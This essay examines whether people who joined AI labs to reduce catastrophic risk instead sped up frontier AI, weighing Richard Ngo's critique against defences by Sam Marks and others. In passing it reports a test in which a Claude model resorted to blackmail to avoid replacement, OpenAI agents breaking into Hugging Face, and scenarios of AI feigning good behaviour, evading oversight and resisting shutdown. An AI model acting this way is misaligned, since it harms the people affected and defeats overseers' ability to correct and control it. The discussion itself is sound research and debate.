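# Safety-motivated recruits who advanced frontier AI, and what their record implies for careers in AI risk

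## How concern about AI risk became a route into AI companies

Since about 2010, people who believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have funded, founded and staffed several of the companies that build it. DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), OpenAI and Anthropic all had such people among their founders or early researchers. Many of them wanted to do safety research next to the most advanced systems, and some thought that if the technology was coming anyway, careful people should build it. Several also made AI more capable. People now openly disagree about whether their involvement reduced or increased the danger, but this open disagreement is fairly recent. Richard Ngo, who did research at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, recalls in *What just happened?* that people worried about AI hardly ever criticised the companies in public before OpenAI released ChatGPT in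 2022.

### The worry

Engineers set an objective for a modern AI system, and training finds behaviour that scores well on it, so they don't write out the behaviour line by line. If the objective leaves out something people care about, the system can score well and still do harm. Dario Amodei, then a safety researcher at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, explained this to Wiblin (2017) in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. He said the same fault can occur in a program that plays a video game, a robot that cleans a house, or an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The harm a mistake can do differs between them. He estimated that self-driving cars had been 99.9% safe for almost a decade, which was still not safe enough for the road, and an AGI would act in a far wider range of situations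 than a car does.

Robert Wiblin, who conducted that interview, was research director of the career adviser 80,000 Hours. In a profile of the problem from the same year, he gave a deliberately simple example in which a drug company gives its algorithms the goal of reducing the incidence of cancer. The algorithms propose a compound that works in early tests, and people all over the world start to take it. Years later, a delayed toxin in the compound kills them all before they are old enough to develop cancer, which meets the goal as the company wrote it. Wiblin answered the obvious objection, that people could switch such a system off, by saying that a capable enough system would appear to behave well until it was certain that nobody could.

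Amodei also worried that a disturbed individual or a hostile state might put an AGI to terrible use, even if the system worked properly and obeyed instructions.

People have disagreed from the start about how likely any of this is. Amodei told Wiblin that there was perhaps a better than even chance that the way to make AI safe would become clear as AGI came closer. He rejected the view that disaster was the default outcome, and compared his work to fitting a fire alarm. Wiblin's profile put the risk of a serious catastrophe within a hundred years at between 1 and 10%. The disagreement has continued since 2017. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and included a section on loss of control. Loss of control could occur if AI systems became able to evade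 oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the report, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted in its own summary that some experts call this implausible and others think it likely enough to matter.

### From a small community to a career recommendation

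Concern about AI risk is older than the community that formed around it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Timeline of AI safety* dates the field's first organisation to 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its stated mission was to create a friendly, self-improving AI, and it turned to reducing the risk from unfriendly AI only later. The idea that people who see the danger should build the machine themselves therefore goes back to the field's first organisation.

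Others took up the subject over the next few years. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper with a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything it can reach into them. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, opened in 2005. In 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where Yudkowsky wrote the posts that later seeded the discussion site LessWrong. The community was small and had close ties to transhumanism, the movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Most of its money came from a few rich donors such as Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

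Effective altruism brought concern about AI risk to a much larger audience. Its adherents try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money or time. *History of effective altruism* traces one of its roots to Peter Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence and Morality". William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in Oxford in 2011 to apply this thinking to careers, and named it after the rough number of hours in a working life. Its staff say they were sceptical about AI risk when they met the idea in 2009, and grew more concerned the more they read.

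In April 2016, 80,000 Hours launched a guide to AI risk with *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*. It saw the main opportunity as research to keep an AI's goals and actions in line with human intentions, even if the AI were much more intelligent than people. In 2025, 80,000 Hours said it had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016.

80,000 Hours ranked problems by their scale, by how few resources they already attracted, and by how far extra effort would help. Wiblin's 2017 profile gave AI risk 15 points out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability. Fewer than 100 people in the world were working on it directly. Spending on safety would reach about $9 million that year, up from $3 million in 2015, while over 100 times as much went into making AI more powerful. There were too few researchers to use all the money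 donors had to give. On those figures, adding one capable person to the field looked very valuable.

According to the profile, researchers in the field mostly worked in academia or at companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. Both companies were on its list of the ten most significant organisations, all of which it described as good places to work. The subtitle of the Amodei interview was about how to train for a job developing AI at one or the other. So people who wanted to reduce the risk from advanced AI found the companies trying hardest to build it near the top of their list of employers. The profile warned readers that they could do harm through strategy work, where careless talk might encourage an arms race, and through public advocacy. Its short passage on technical research had no such warning.

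Many people took the advice, but the evidence for how many comes mainly from the organisation that gave it. 80,000 Hours (2020) credited such arguments, made by itself and other effective altruists, with "lots of career changes" and millions of dollars in donations. Todd's biography for Super Data Science Podcast's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* refers to thousands of changed careers across all causes, including those of people who helped launch the field of AI safety. Neither source shows how many people went to AI companies. By 2025, 80,000 Hours was citing jobs at AI companies as an example of roles in which people can accidentally do a lot of harm.

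### Terms, and the test for a case

A *safety-motivated recruit* is a person who entered AI, as a funder, founder or employee, mainly out of concern about its catastrophic risks. Daniel Ziegler, a clear example, told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *PhD or programming?*, that he came to AI through effective altruism. He took leave from a Stanford doctorate after two weeks, later spent six weeks preparing for OpenAI's interview, and joined its safety team. A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, as OpenAI did in 2020 with the language model GPT-3.

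*Capabilities work* is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, such as training a larger language model that writes better code. *Alignment research* is work meant to make AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. In one early experiment, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from people's repeated judgments of which of two attempts looked better.

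Capabilities work is defined by its effects and alignment research by its intentions, so a single project can be both. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used people's judgements to train language models to summarise articles and to continue a text in a given style. They hoped that learning from human judgement, once it worked for language, would help make AI training methods "practical and safe for real-world tasks". The same experiments were thus meant to improve both capability ("practical") and alignment ("safe"). Careers can combine the two as well, since many of the jobs in which a person can learn enough about AI to contribute to safety also advance capabilities, as 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* points out.

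The *counterfactual effect* of a person or decision is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. An engineer who takes a post that an equally good runner-up would have filled may change very little, even while working on a historic product. The *sign* of an effect is whether it makes the level of risk better or worse, whatever its size. If a researcher brings about both a powerful model and a partial means of controlling it a year early, the effect is large, but its sign is unknown until someone works out which of the two mattered more.

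A person counts as a case only if their concern about risk was on record by the time they entered the field and they had a traceable part in an advance, such as writing or co-writing a key paper or leading a project or company. The date matters because people have good reason to remember their motives favorably, especially at companies that recruit on a promise of safety.

Shane Legg passes the test because, according to Ngo, he had given talks warning about the risk from AGI before he co-founded DeepMind. Paul Christiano passes too. He was active on LessWrong from 2010 and was doing substantial alignment research by 2013, before he joined OpenAI and helped to develop training from human feedback. Amodei also passes, though his case is more mixed. He said he moved from biophysics to AI because building intelligence had come to look like the best way to understand it, and he spoke to Wiblin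 as warmly about ending disease as about avoiding disaster. But he was co-lead author of a well-known paper on AI safety in 2016, the year he joined OpenAI, and he gave the chance to think about safety there as a reason for joining.

Ordinary machine-learning researchers fail this test, however much they have advanced the field, because they never worked in it to reduce catastrophic risk. Late converts fail it too. Catherine Olsson, who appeared on the same podcast as Ziegler, had joined OpenAI as a software engineer partly for "ordinary reasons of career prestige and high pay" and partly because friends were worried about AI and she wanted to see what the talk was about. She grew more concerned after she arrived and noticed how few people were thinking seriously about the long term. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, is also a late convert. He helped create modern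 deep learning decades before he made its dangers his main subject. People who were clearly concerned about risk but had no part in an advance fail the test as well. Ziegler also had an offer from MIRI, and he would probably be in this group if he had accepted it.

The test can only establish what people put on record. Ngo concedes that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and he suspects that similar attractions distorted the reasoning of colleagues who joined before him.

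### The main events

- 2010: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London, with the aim of building AGI.
- 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory that is to spread the benefits of AI widely.
- 2017: Christiano, Legg, Amodei and three co-authors from OpenAI and DeepMind publish the first paper on what became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model with a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs.
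- 2020: OpenAI unveils GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors.
- 2021: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI staff start Anthropic.
- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT at the end of November, and competing chatbots from Microsoft, Google and Anthropic follow within months.
- Late 2026: Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic make the strongest AI models available to the public.

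### The question

Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that he did not see anything he did as slowing AI down. If anything, it might speed progress up a little, though probably not by much. Three years later he led the effort to scale up GPT-3. Reaching a given level of AI capability sooner, or *acceleration*, can leave less time to learn how to control it. This is the main way people who meant to reduce the risk from AI may have added to it.

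Someone who joins a frontier lab to make AI safer has to consider whether their work will do harm instead. Talent and hard work don't remove that risk, because they increase the effect whether it is good or bad. A donor who buys mosquito nets to prevent malaria may be unsure how many lives the gift will save, but rarely has to worry that it will cause deaths.

If people who meant to reduce a risk may have increased it, is the expected effect of such a career positive? The expected effect is the average of the possible effects, weighted by their probabilities. A career that would most likely do some good can still have a negative expected effect if the less likely harm is large enough.

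## The view that the record condemns the strategy

One answer is that people choosing these careers can't trust their own estimate of the effect, and that the record shows why. Richard Ngo makes the fullest case for it in *What just happened?*, which he published in August 2026 after working at both DeepMind and OpenAI. He is not the only person close to the LessWrong community to turn against the strategy, as the title of Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* makes plain. Ngo writes his case as a history, but it rests on four premises:

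1. People who feared AI were central to each of the main steps that led to today's systems.
2. Those steps sped AI up.
3. The safety gains that were supposed to justify the steps were smaller than promised, or never came.
4. People in the field still use the reasoning that justified the steps.

Ngo concludes that calling work "alignment research" is no longer a reason to think it is good for the world. He also thinks the alignment community has lost any moral right to seek power on altruistic grounds.

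Few dispute that safety-motivated researchers helped advance frontier AI. Ngo finds that alignment researchers were behind the scaling of language models, training from human feedback, and all three of the ChatGPT-like systems that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic developed in 2022. Two authors from outside the field, Sebastian Mallaby and Karen Hao, noticed the same pattern.

It is harder to say how much these people sped up AI. Hao argues that large language models could only have come from OpenAI. Ngo disagrees because he thinks she underrates the steady fall in the cost of computing. But he thinks an early start did matter, because progress in AI builds on itself and the launch of ChatGPT drew many billions of dollars into the field. One commenter on his post thought the community had brought AI forward by two to four years at most, but showed no calculation.

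The premise about safety gains is the most contested. Several researchers had justified training from human feedback as a first step towards *scalable oversight*, meaning methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check. Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, the next step never came. He credits some research at the labs, above all the early work of Chris Olah's team at Anthropic on what happens inside neural networks. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied that Ngo seemed to assume that the rest had almost no benefit. Marks has a point, because Ngo doesn't try to measure that benefit.

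Ngo's main example of reasoning still in use is the effort to automate alignment research. A model that gets better at alignment research will almost certainly get better at capabilities research too. People defend the work by describing situations in which a model improves at one without improving at the other, but Ngo expects the work to speed up AI's self-improvement much more than they think.

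### Pessimization and pragmatic alignment

Ngo uses the word *pessimization* for producing the opposite of one's stated goal, rather than merely failing to achieve it. His example from another field is technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth, which could also be used to steer one towards it. Dangerous asteroids are so rare that this misuse may be the bigger risk. Warnings about AI can backfire in a similar way, because ambitious people learn from them how powerful the technology could be. If nobody can suggest a useful way to reduce the danger, some of those people will start a company to build it.

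*“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* objects that ordinary mistakes explain most such cases in activist movements, and that it is more useful to examine each mistake directly. That is a reasonable objection to the word, and Ngo has accepted that it should count against the concept if he can't specify the mechanisms more precisely. But he does describe a mechanism for AI, and readers can judge it whatever they call it.

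His term *pragmatic alignment* covers people who justify projects by their expected effect on how AGI turns out and accept this kind of argument from others, but almost never say in public that someone is misusing it.

The future could go in many ways, so a person who wants to do a project can nearly always find a scenario in which it helps. Ngo compares many such arguments to an investor's promise to ride a stock-market bubble and sell before it bursts. In both cases the result depends on the actions of other people who are making similar calculations.

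A justification can also be stretched gradually. In Ngo's simplified version of the history, Paul Christiano first worked directly on how people could oversee an AI more capable than themselves. At OpenAI he ran experiments with human feedback that he saw as preparation for that work. Dario Amodei then justified scaling up language models partly by arguing that such experiments needed better models. Each step sounds reasonable, but by the end "alignment" includes building the most powerful language model in the world, whether or not anyone has got closer to solving the original problem.

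Ngo sees the same weakness in arguments about *overhang*, a stock of unused resources, such as computing power, that someone could later exploit quickly, causing a sudden jump in capability. Using up the resources early may therefore be safer. People in the field have used this reasoning to defend faster algorithmic progress, more investment and greater public awareness of AI's abilities. Ngo says that each time they assumed something else would hold progress back later, but that once safety-minded people have found a reason to speed up every input, nothing is left to hold it back. A commenter replied that Ngo had misread the argument, because everyone agreed that capabilities work would bring powerful AI sooner, and the hope was that progress through the most dangerous stage would be slower.

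Another common argument was that someone else would do the work anyway. Ngo observes that by 2022, the person most likely to do it instead was often another researcher who was worried about alignment and was using the same argument.

Ngo attributes some of the public silence about AI companies to fear. He discovered that he had once strongly downvoted a post by Adam Shimi on the community's reluctance to criticise them, and he thinks he did so for fear of alienating OpenAI. People argued more in private. A commenter who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI remembers telling colleagues that "if models can look up information online, they'll be more honest" was a poor reason to build a model that browses the web. Someone deciding whether to apply to OpenAI would probably not have heard that objection.

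In an exchange with Marks, Ngo compared the outcome to that of an imaginary movement that sees the First World War coming and tries to prevent it. Its warnings about modern weapons inspire several governments to set up research departments, and some of its leaders go to work there on more accurate targeting, which they say will spare civilians. After a while the movement can no longer tell its sincere members from those who are lying or making excuses for work they wanted to do anyway.

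### Whether the charge needs an estimate of the harm

Ngo is confident that nobody should entrust great power to people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they intend, or trust a community that fails to hold such people to account. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because that would take large-scale reasoning about consequences that he doesn't think he can do reliably.

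Ngo accuses safety-motivated people of reasoning badly, which is easy to confuse with accusing them of causing harm. A driver who runs a red light on an empty road has driven badly but hurt nobody, while a careful driver can still hit a child who runs out between parked cars.

The people Ngo criticises mostly agreed that acceleration was bad, all else equal, but thought that other effects of their work could outweigh it. A commenter whom Ngo addresses as Lukas argued that to show they were wrong by their own standards, Ngo has to say how large the harm was and compare it with the benefits. Marks recognised himself in Ngo's description of Christiano's choices. He agreed that he should change course if those choices had made things worse, but he too wanted a more careful analysis of whether they had.

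Ngo answered that the amount of rationalisation discredits the community, regardless of the amount of harm. He doesn't think he can show that a clear-eyed assessment would find net harm, because the defences rest on counterfactuals that nobody can evaluate well. His evidence is how people argue. They often appeal to a counterfactual without saying what it is, and they don't seem to change their minds after events as large as the release of ChatGPT. He wants the community to treat any appeal to a counterfactual that is very hard to evaluate as a rationalisation by default, unless the person making it has shown a lot of integrity, for example by criticising their own employer. The response was that such a rule would demand too much conformity and exclude too many strategies that might be good.

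This answer is partly right. One can show that someone argued badly without knowing how things turned out, and Ngo's clearest example is Sam Altman. Altman told him that faster progress towards AGI would help relieve an overhang of computing power, and Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power. But few of the researchers in Ngo's history contradicted themselves so plainly, and his guesses about motives have sometimes been wrong. He wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper on scaling, but withdrew the claim after commenters produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months and that Amodei had opposed publishing it. When another commenter pointed out that even the pessimistic Yudkowsky had praised early work on human feedback, Ngo said this moved him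 a little towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. He has a stronger case that the community failed to question convenient arguments than that any particular researcher was fooling himself.

The commenters also disagreed about what counts as producing the opposite of one's goal. One of them, Tom, thought the charge was fair against people who had promised *differential progress*, which means advancing safety faster than capabilities even if both advance. He expected that alignment would be further along at today's level of capability if everyone worried about AI had refused to do capabilities work. A reply in the same thread held that the right comparison is with a world in which these people had done nothing. Otherwise, one could accuse effective altruists of harming farm animals because some of them chose to work on other problems. By that standard,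 the writer thought, the AI safety community had succeeded in differential progress, and Ngo has not shown otherwise.

### Ngo's proposed standards

Ngo thinks people can't reliably judge their own effect, so he proposes rules of conduct that depend less on that judgment. The main rule is to assume that you are choosing for many more people than yourself. Others may copy your decision or take it as permission, and people who think alike tend to reach the same conclusion independently. Ngo adds that underestimating your influence is worse than overestimating it, because your choices matter more when you have more influence. He expects that someone who followed this rule would be much less likely to join an unethical organisation to limit its damage, or to defend racing by saying "we're the good guys".

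The rule weakens the argument that somebody else would do the work, since many of the other candidates would be following the same rule. But another commenter imagined a world in which everyone worried about AI had avoided such work for the past 15 years. In that world, Google Brain, Facebook and Nvidia would still have built AI, more slowly, and no head of a leading lab would be on record about the danger. Someone who thinks that world is worse than ours could follow Ngo's rule and still take the job. Applying the rule therefore still requires judging what would have happened otherwise, and Ngo hoped to rely less on that kind of judgement.

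Ngo also asks people to state in advance which beliefs their decision depends on, to admit it if events disprove one of them, and to say publicly if they now have a different reason. He wants individuals to do this in their own names, because a group statement leaves nobody responsible. Ngo argues that if Amodei had said publicly that he intended Anthropic not to advance capabilities, his employees and the wider community could have responded properly when the company began advancing them. This standard is easier to apply than the one about choosing for many people, and a new recruit can meet it by writing down what would make them leave.

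Ngo adds that integrity sometimes means giving up money, prestige or power. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, described the consequences for his group. In early 2023 it could see several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to work through a problem as people do on paper. It published none of them and went on with its theoretical research. Kulveit wrote that nobody gives credit for steps not taken, and that for some time the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money. He also noted that Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo holds up as a model of integrity for how he left OpenAI, got much of his audience by having worked there. Ngo conceded that part of his own audience and resources also came from having worked at OpenAI. He said he was mainly addressing a small number of people who could live by these standards, and did not expect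 to change the direction of the whole community.

### Two stronger versions

Other critics do claim that the work causes harm. Remmelt Ellen objected to the 80,000 Hours job board because it listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. In his view, even safety researchers who never work on capabilities may do net harm, because their presence makes a lab look careful. This can help the company avoid stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers, some of whom will make its models more powerful. He also argues that safety researchers can't keep up with scaling, so their role becomes nearly ceremonial, and he would prefer that the labs not hire for such roles at all.

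Ellen makes exceptions for staff who narrow the uses a company designs its systems for, as makers of other machines do, and for those willing to blow the whistle on bad practice. His argument depends on how much safety teams achieve. If their work makes models substantially safer, that benefit could outweigh the good publicity it gives the company.

The other version of this view is that speeding up AI is wrong regardless of the benefits. Two of the anonymous experts whom 80,000 Hours asked about such jobs come close to this. Expert 3 expects that if AGI arrives well before anyone knows how to control it, it will probably kill everyone, because people can't coordinate well enough to stop the most over-optimistic developers. Expert 3 considers the benefits of learning how the labs work or influencing colleagues very small by comparison.

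Expert 3 supports this with an example in which humanity lasts five years after inventing AGI, and a certain safety problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and ten years with one. If progress is steady, five years with an AGI are enough to solve half of the problem. Researchers have to solve the other half before AGI arrives, which takes ten years. If AGI is less than ten years away, they will run out of time, and anyone who brings AGI closer makes the shortfall worse.

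The figures are only illustrative, and the conclusion depends on a very high estimate of the danger. Someone who thinks AGI would probably go well even without a solution to this problem can reasonably give more weight to the benefits of working at a lab. Ngo's argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on such a high estimate.

Expert 5 is just as pessimistic and objects most to openness. Expert 5 considers it unacceptable on any ethical theory to publish advances in capabilities, release models openly, or show off results that draw more people and money into the field. But Expert 5 would let people work for an AI company that keeps its research private and isn't pushing the limits of what AI can do. Expert 3 would also allow some research that advances capabilities, if a team focused on alignment does it in strict privacy and can recognise when a system is unsafe to release.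 But Expert 3 warns that most teams that promise to be private when it matters will go on publishing until it is too late.

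## The view that the record is defensible on balance

People who defend the record accept much of Ngo's history, including that researchers who feared AI helped speed up its development. But they think the good those researchers did, or the worse outcomes they prevented, outweighs the harm. Nobody has set out the whole case in one place; its parts appear in a job announcement, a funder's essay and long comment threads, and few defenders would accept all of it. Several of them work at a frontier lab or fund the movement's recruitment, so they have a stake in the conclusion.

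### Who builds it

The simplest defence assumes that somebody will build powerful AI whatever worried people do. One commenter on *What just happened?* wrote that "AI will be built by people who build AI", so those people had better care about the risk. The commenter believed that success at alignment depends heavily on how careful the builders are, and that attempts to stop AI will very probably fail. If both are true, persuading frightened people to leave the labs is dangerous, because the people who remain will be less careful.

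Joe Carlsmith makes a similar argument in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He is a philosopher who studied AI risk for nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety work, and left in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He feels worse about today's AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He thinks a lab can do some useful things that outsiders can't do as well, such as publishing credible evidence that its own models are dangerous. He judges that this outweighs the company's part in the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He would also consider working at a lab that did harm overall, provided his own work there did good.

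The claim that AI was "coming anyway" can mean that it would have arrived eventually or at about the same time. The first is much easier to defend, but someone who brings AI forward by three years has changed something even if its arrival was certain. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin denies that it was certain. He thinks the companies could not go ahead if everyone knew what many LessWrong readers know. That condition is very unlikely to be met, and no leading lab has stopped so far. But his argument is a fair reminder that acting as though AI is inevitable helps to make it inevitable.

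It is also unclear how much fear of AI changes how a person builds it. Ngo replied that the community has put far too much weight on the words "I care about x-risk" (existential risk) as evidence that the concern guides someone's decisions. Another commenter pointed out that lab heads want to survive like everyone else, and would probably adopt a convincing alignment plan once enough people backed it. In that case a careful founder adds less than defenders of the record assume, because a careless one would use the same plan. Until such a plan exists, though, a lot depends on the judgement of whoever decides whether to train or release a model. The defence is therefore stronger for founders and executives than for engineers who have no say in those decisions.

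### Credit for the safety field

The movement that produced several of the labs' founders also produced many of the people who now work on safety, and its defenders think critics should count both groups. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal 2026) defends the courses, fellowships, student groups and conferences that bring people into the field. Bergal helps fund them at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), where her team gave away over $150 million in 2025.

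A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* wrote that such work has probably done strong net harm so far, if its results include the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that anyone who counts harms that broadly must count benefits the same way, including a long public record of altruistic concern about AI and a community that people turn to for advice on what to do about it. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from faster AI progress, but also found it quite plausible that the total was negative. Another defender, who was more confident, doubted that slower progress would have given the world much useful time and expected that without the movement people would face the same risks "more blindly".

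Bergal's main evidence that the movement built the field is a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Without prompting, 60% named a programme or organisation her team funded as one of the four biggest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. Individual accounts are consistent with this. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, says that Apollo Research, which he founded to test models for deception, would not exist without MATS, a training programme for safety researchers.

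Bergal warns that her team gathered the sample ad hoc, partly through the organisations whose influence the team was measuring, and that a questionnaire from a funder may have reminded respondents of what that funder supports. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* also argues that the field would have grown much less without deliberate recruitment, but it cites what appears to be the same survey.

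A survey like this can only show that the programmes changed careers. Some of the respondents worked at AI labs, and whether their jobs there reduced the risk is disputed. Bergal's personal best guess is that groups focused on catastrophic risk have done much more good than harm, even counting the damage done by Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist donor whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in fraud. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety organisation Redwood Research, told her that such work had probably left people much better placed to deal with AI than they would otherwise be, but he gave no estimate either.

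Critics also worry that training programmes supply the labs with capabilities researchers. A commenter from MATS reported that its alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. Another commenter argued, using invented numbers, that a much worse ratio would still be acceptable. If the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. This is an improvement if the danger depends on the ratio, but not if it depends mainly on how soon powerful systems arrive, because 500 more people would be speeding up their development. The calculation also assumes that safety researchers never speed up capabilities, but Ngo's history is about safety researchers who did.

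The movement can also claim some credit for making AI risk a political issue. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team on an experiment in which a Claude model, placed in a fictional company, resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. The researcher told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have results for policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people". The remark is good evidence of what the team wanted, but it doesn't show whether any policymaker acted differently. Outside researchers can also run many such tests on released models, so the warning may not have required safety-minded people inside a lab.

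### Marks's reply to Ngo

Marks, of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote the most careful reply to *What just happened?*. He told Ngo that he was probably a central example of the people Ngo wanted to persuade to do something else. He restated the challenge as an argument with two premises. The first is that he follows much the same policy as Christiano and Jan Leike, another leading alignment researcher who worked on human feedback. The second is that Christiano and Leike made things worse. The conclusion is that he should change his policy.

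Marks accepts that he follows the same policy and that bad results would be a reason to drop it. He said he wouldn't argue that this time will be different. His only objection is that no one has shown the results to be bad.

Much of Ngo's evidence of harm is that alignment research made AI more valuable to customers and so attracted investment. Marks agrees that this happened in many of Ngo's cases, but he considers it basically inevitable because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. A chatbot that ignores its instructions, for example, is both a bad product and badly aligned. Marks expects progress on the deeper problems, which may appear only in much more capable systems, to improve today's products too. Commercial success therefore does not prove that alignment research failed.

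It also doesn't prove that the research succeeded, since work that only increased capabilities would have made the products better too. "Inevitable" may also be too strong. A *Safetywashing* co-author reported in the same comments that about half of the safety benchmarks the team tested were closely correlated with general capability, including those that measure how well a model matches human preferences. The rest were not, which suggests that researchers have some choice about how closely their work is tied to capabilities. But this evidence is indirect, because a correlation shows that more capable models score higher on a safety test, not that working on the test makes models more capable.

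As for benefits, Marks thinks people often talk as if AI safety were in the worst possible state, and he described ways it could be worse. Current models could already cause a great deal of havoc, but they mostly refrain, with some help from safeguards. He grants that they sometimes cause a medium amount. They also write out a rough account of their thoughts in ordinary language, which people can monitor, whereas they might have reasoned in a form nobody could read. And they are somewhat useful for tasks where success is hard to measure. Developers could instead have ended up with systems that were superb at increasing a bank balance but useless for investigating why another AI had misbehaved.

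These differences matter to Marks because he hopes to make AI safe one generation at a time. Each generation must not seize control, and must be capable and trustworthy enough to help people make the next one safe. If this has any chance of working, a slightly better-behaved model today improves the odds for its successors. Ngo objected that nobody can reliably measure how close a system is to taking over, so a lab could believe the plan was working until it failed.

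Ngo agreed that many things have gone much better than expected, but put most of that down to luck. Marks replied that there had been plenty of luck and that one should separate it from the results of safety work, though neither tried to do so in detail. He thinks all three advantages probably owe a lot to the decision to build AI from language models. Safety researchers can take credit for that only if they made the decision more likely, in which case they also bear some responsibility for how fast language models advanced.

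A further difficulty, raised by a LessWrong user called Raemon, is that safety researchers may gain no extra time by solving problems early if customers and politicians can see them, because companies would have worked on those problems anyway once they became obvious. Companies have an especially strong reason to do so after an incident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Someone replied that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to start work on it long before it is obvious enough for the world to wait for a solution. Having a solution early could still help in that interval. But Marks himself says that staff who aren't mainly motivated by safety can often do the alignment work that goes into commercial products. Some of the good behaviour of today's models would probably exist without any safety-motivated recruits.

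Marks also concedes that the arguments about overhang were bad or half-baked in retrospect, though he still thinks Christiano's defence of human feedback mostly holds up. He thinks speeding up one's preferred AI company is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world. So he defends alignment research at the labs, which is only part of the record, but not racing. He also leaves the burden of proof with Ngo, who doesn't believe anyone can do the analysis Marks asked for. Without that analysis, Marks can fairly say that nobody has shown his policy to be harmful, but he hasn't shown that it did more good than harm.

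### The accounting objection

One commenter said that people who think speeding everything up makes it safer are committing "a kind of accounting fraud", because they assume that the good effects of their work would not have happened without them but that the bad effects would have happened anyway.

Suppose a hypothetical researcher's work does 10 units of harm by speeding AI up and 6 units of good by making it safer. If there is an 80% chance that somebody else would have done the same harm, the researcher is responsible for only 2 units of it. Counting all 6 units of good then gives a total of plus 4. But if there is also an 80% chance that somebody else would have done the good, the researcher is responsible for only 1.2 units of it, and the total is minus 0.8. When replaceability applies equally to the good and the harm, it reduces both but can't turn a negative total into a positive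 one.

Someone replied that counterfactual accounting "cuts both ways", and that even a lab with no commercial ambitions would need models about as capable as its rivals' to have much influence on safety. That is a reason to want such a lab, but it doesn't correct the tally of costs and benefits. Habryka's rule of counting both equally broadly is a better answer, because it removes the bias without assuming whether the benefits outweigh the costs.

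A defender can still discount the harm more than the good, but only by arguing that the replacement would have done the same damage and been less useful for safety. This is plausible if an indifferent founder would have taken the place of a worried one. It is much less plausible in cases like Ngo's from 2022, where the replacement would often have been another alignment researcher.

### Two comparison worlds

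Counting benefits and harms by the same standard still requires deciding what to compare the record with. Imagine a volunteer fire brigade that pays for its engine by selling fireworks. More houses would burn down without the brigade, but fewer would burn down if it kept fighting fires and stopped selling fireworks, as long as it could still afford the engine. The town is better off with the brigade even though the brigade is causing fires.

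The commenters who disagreed about differential progress were making these two comparisons. Tom imagined the world without the community's capabilities work, while the person who answered him imagined it without the community at all, so they reached opposite verdicts. Tom then agreed that alignment was probably no worse off than if the community had never existed. He still thought the community had done worse than it could have with obvious alternatives, such as staying out of the labs.

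Both of them asked how good alignment is at a given level of capability, but not when AI reaches that level. Without the movement, the world might know less about alignment when it reached today's level of AI, but it might also get there several years later, with more time to pass laws and build institutions. So even a favourable answer to their question would not settle whether the movement had reduced the risk overall.

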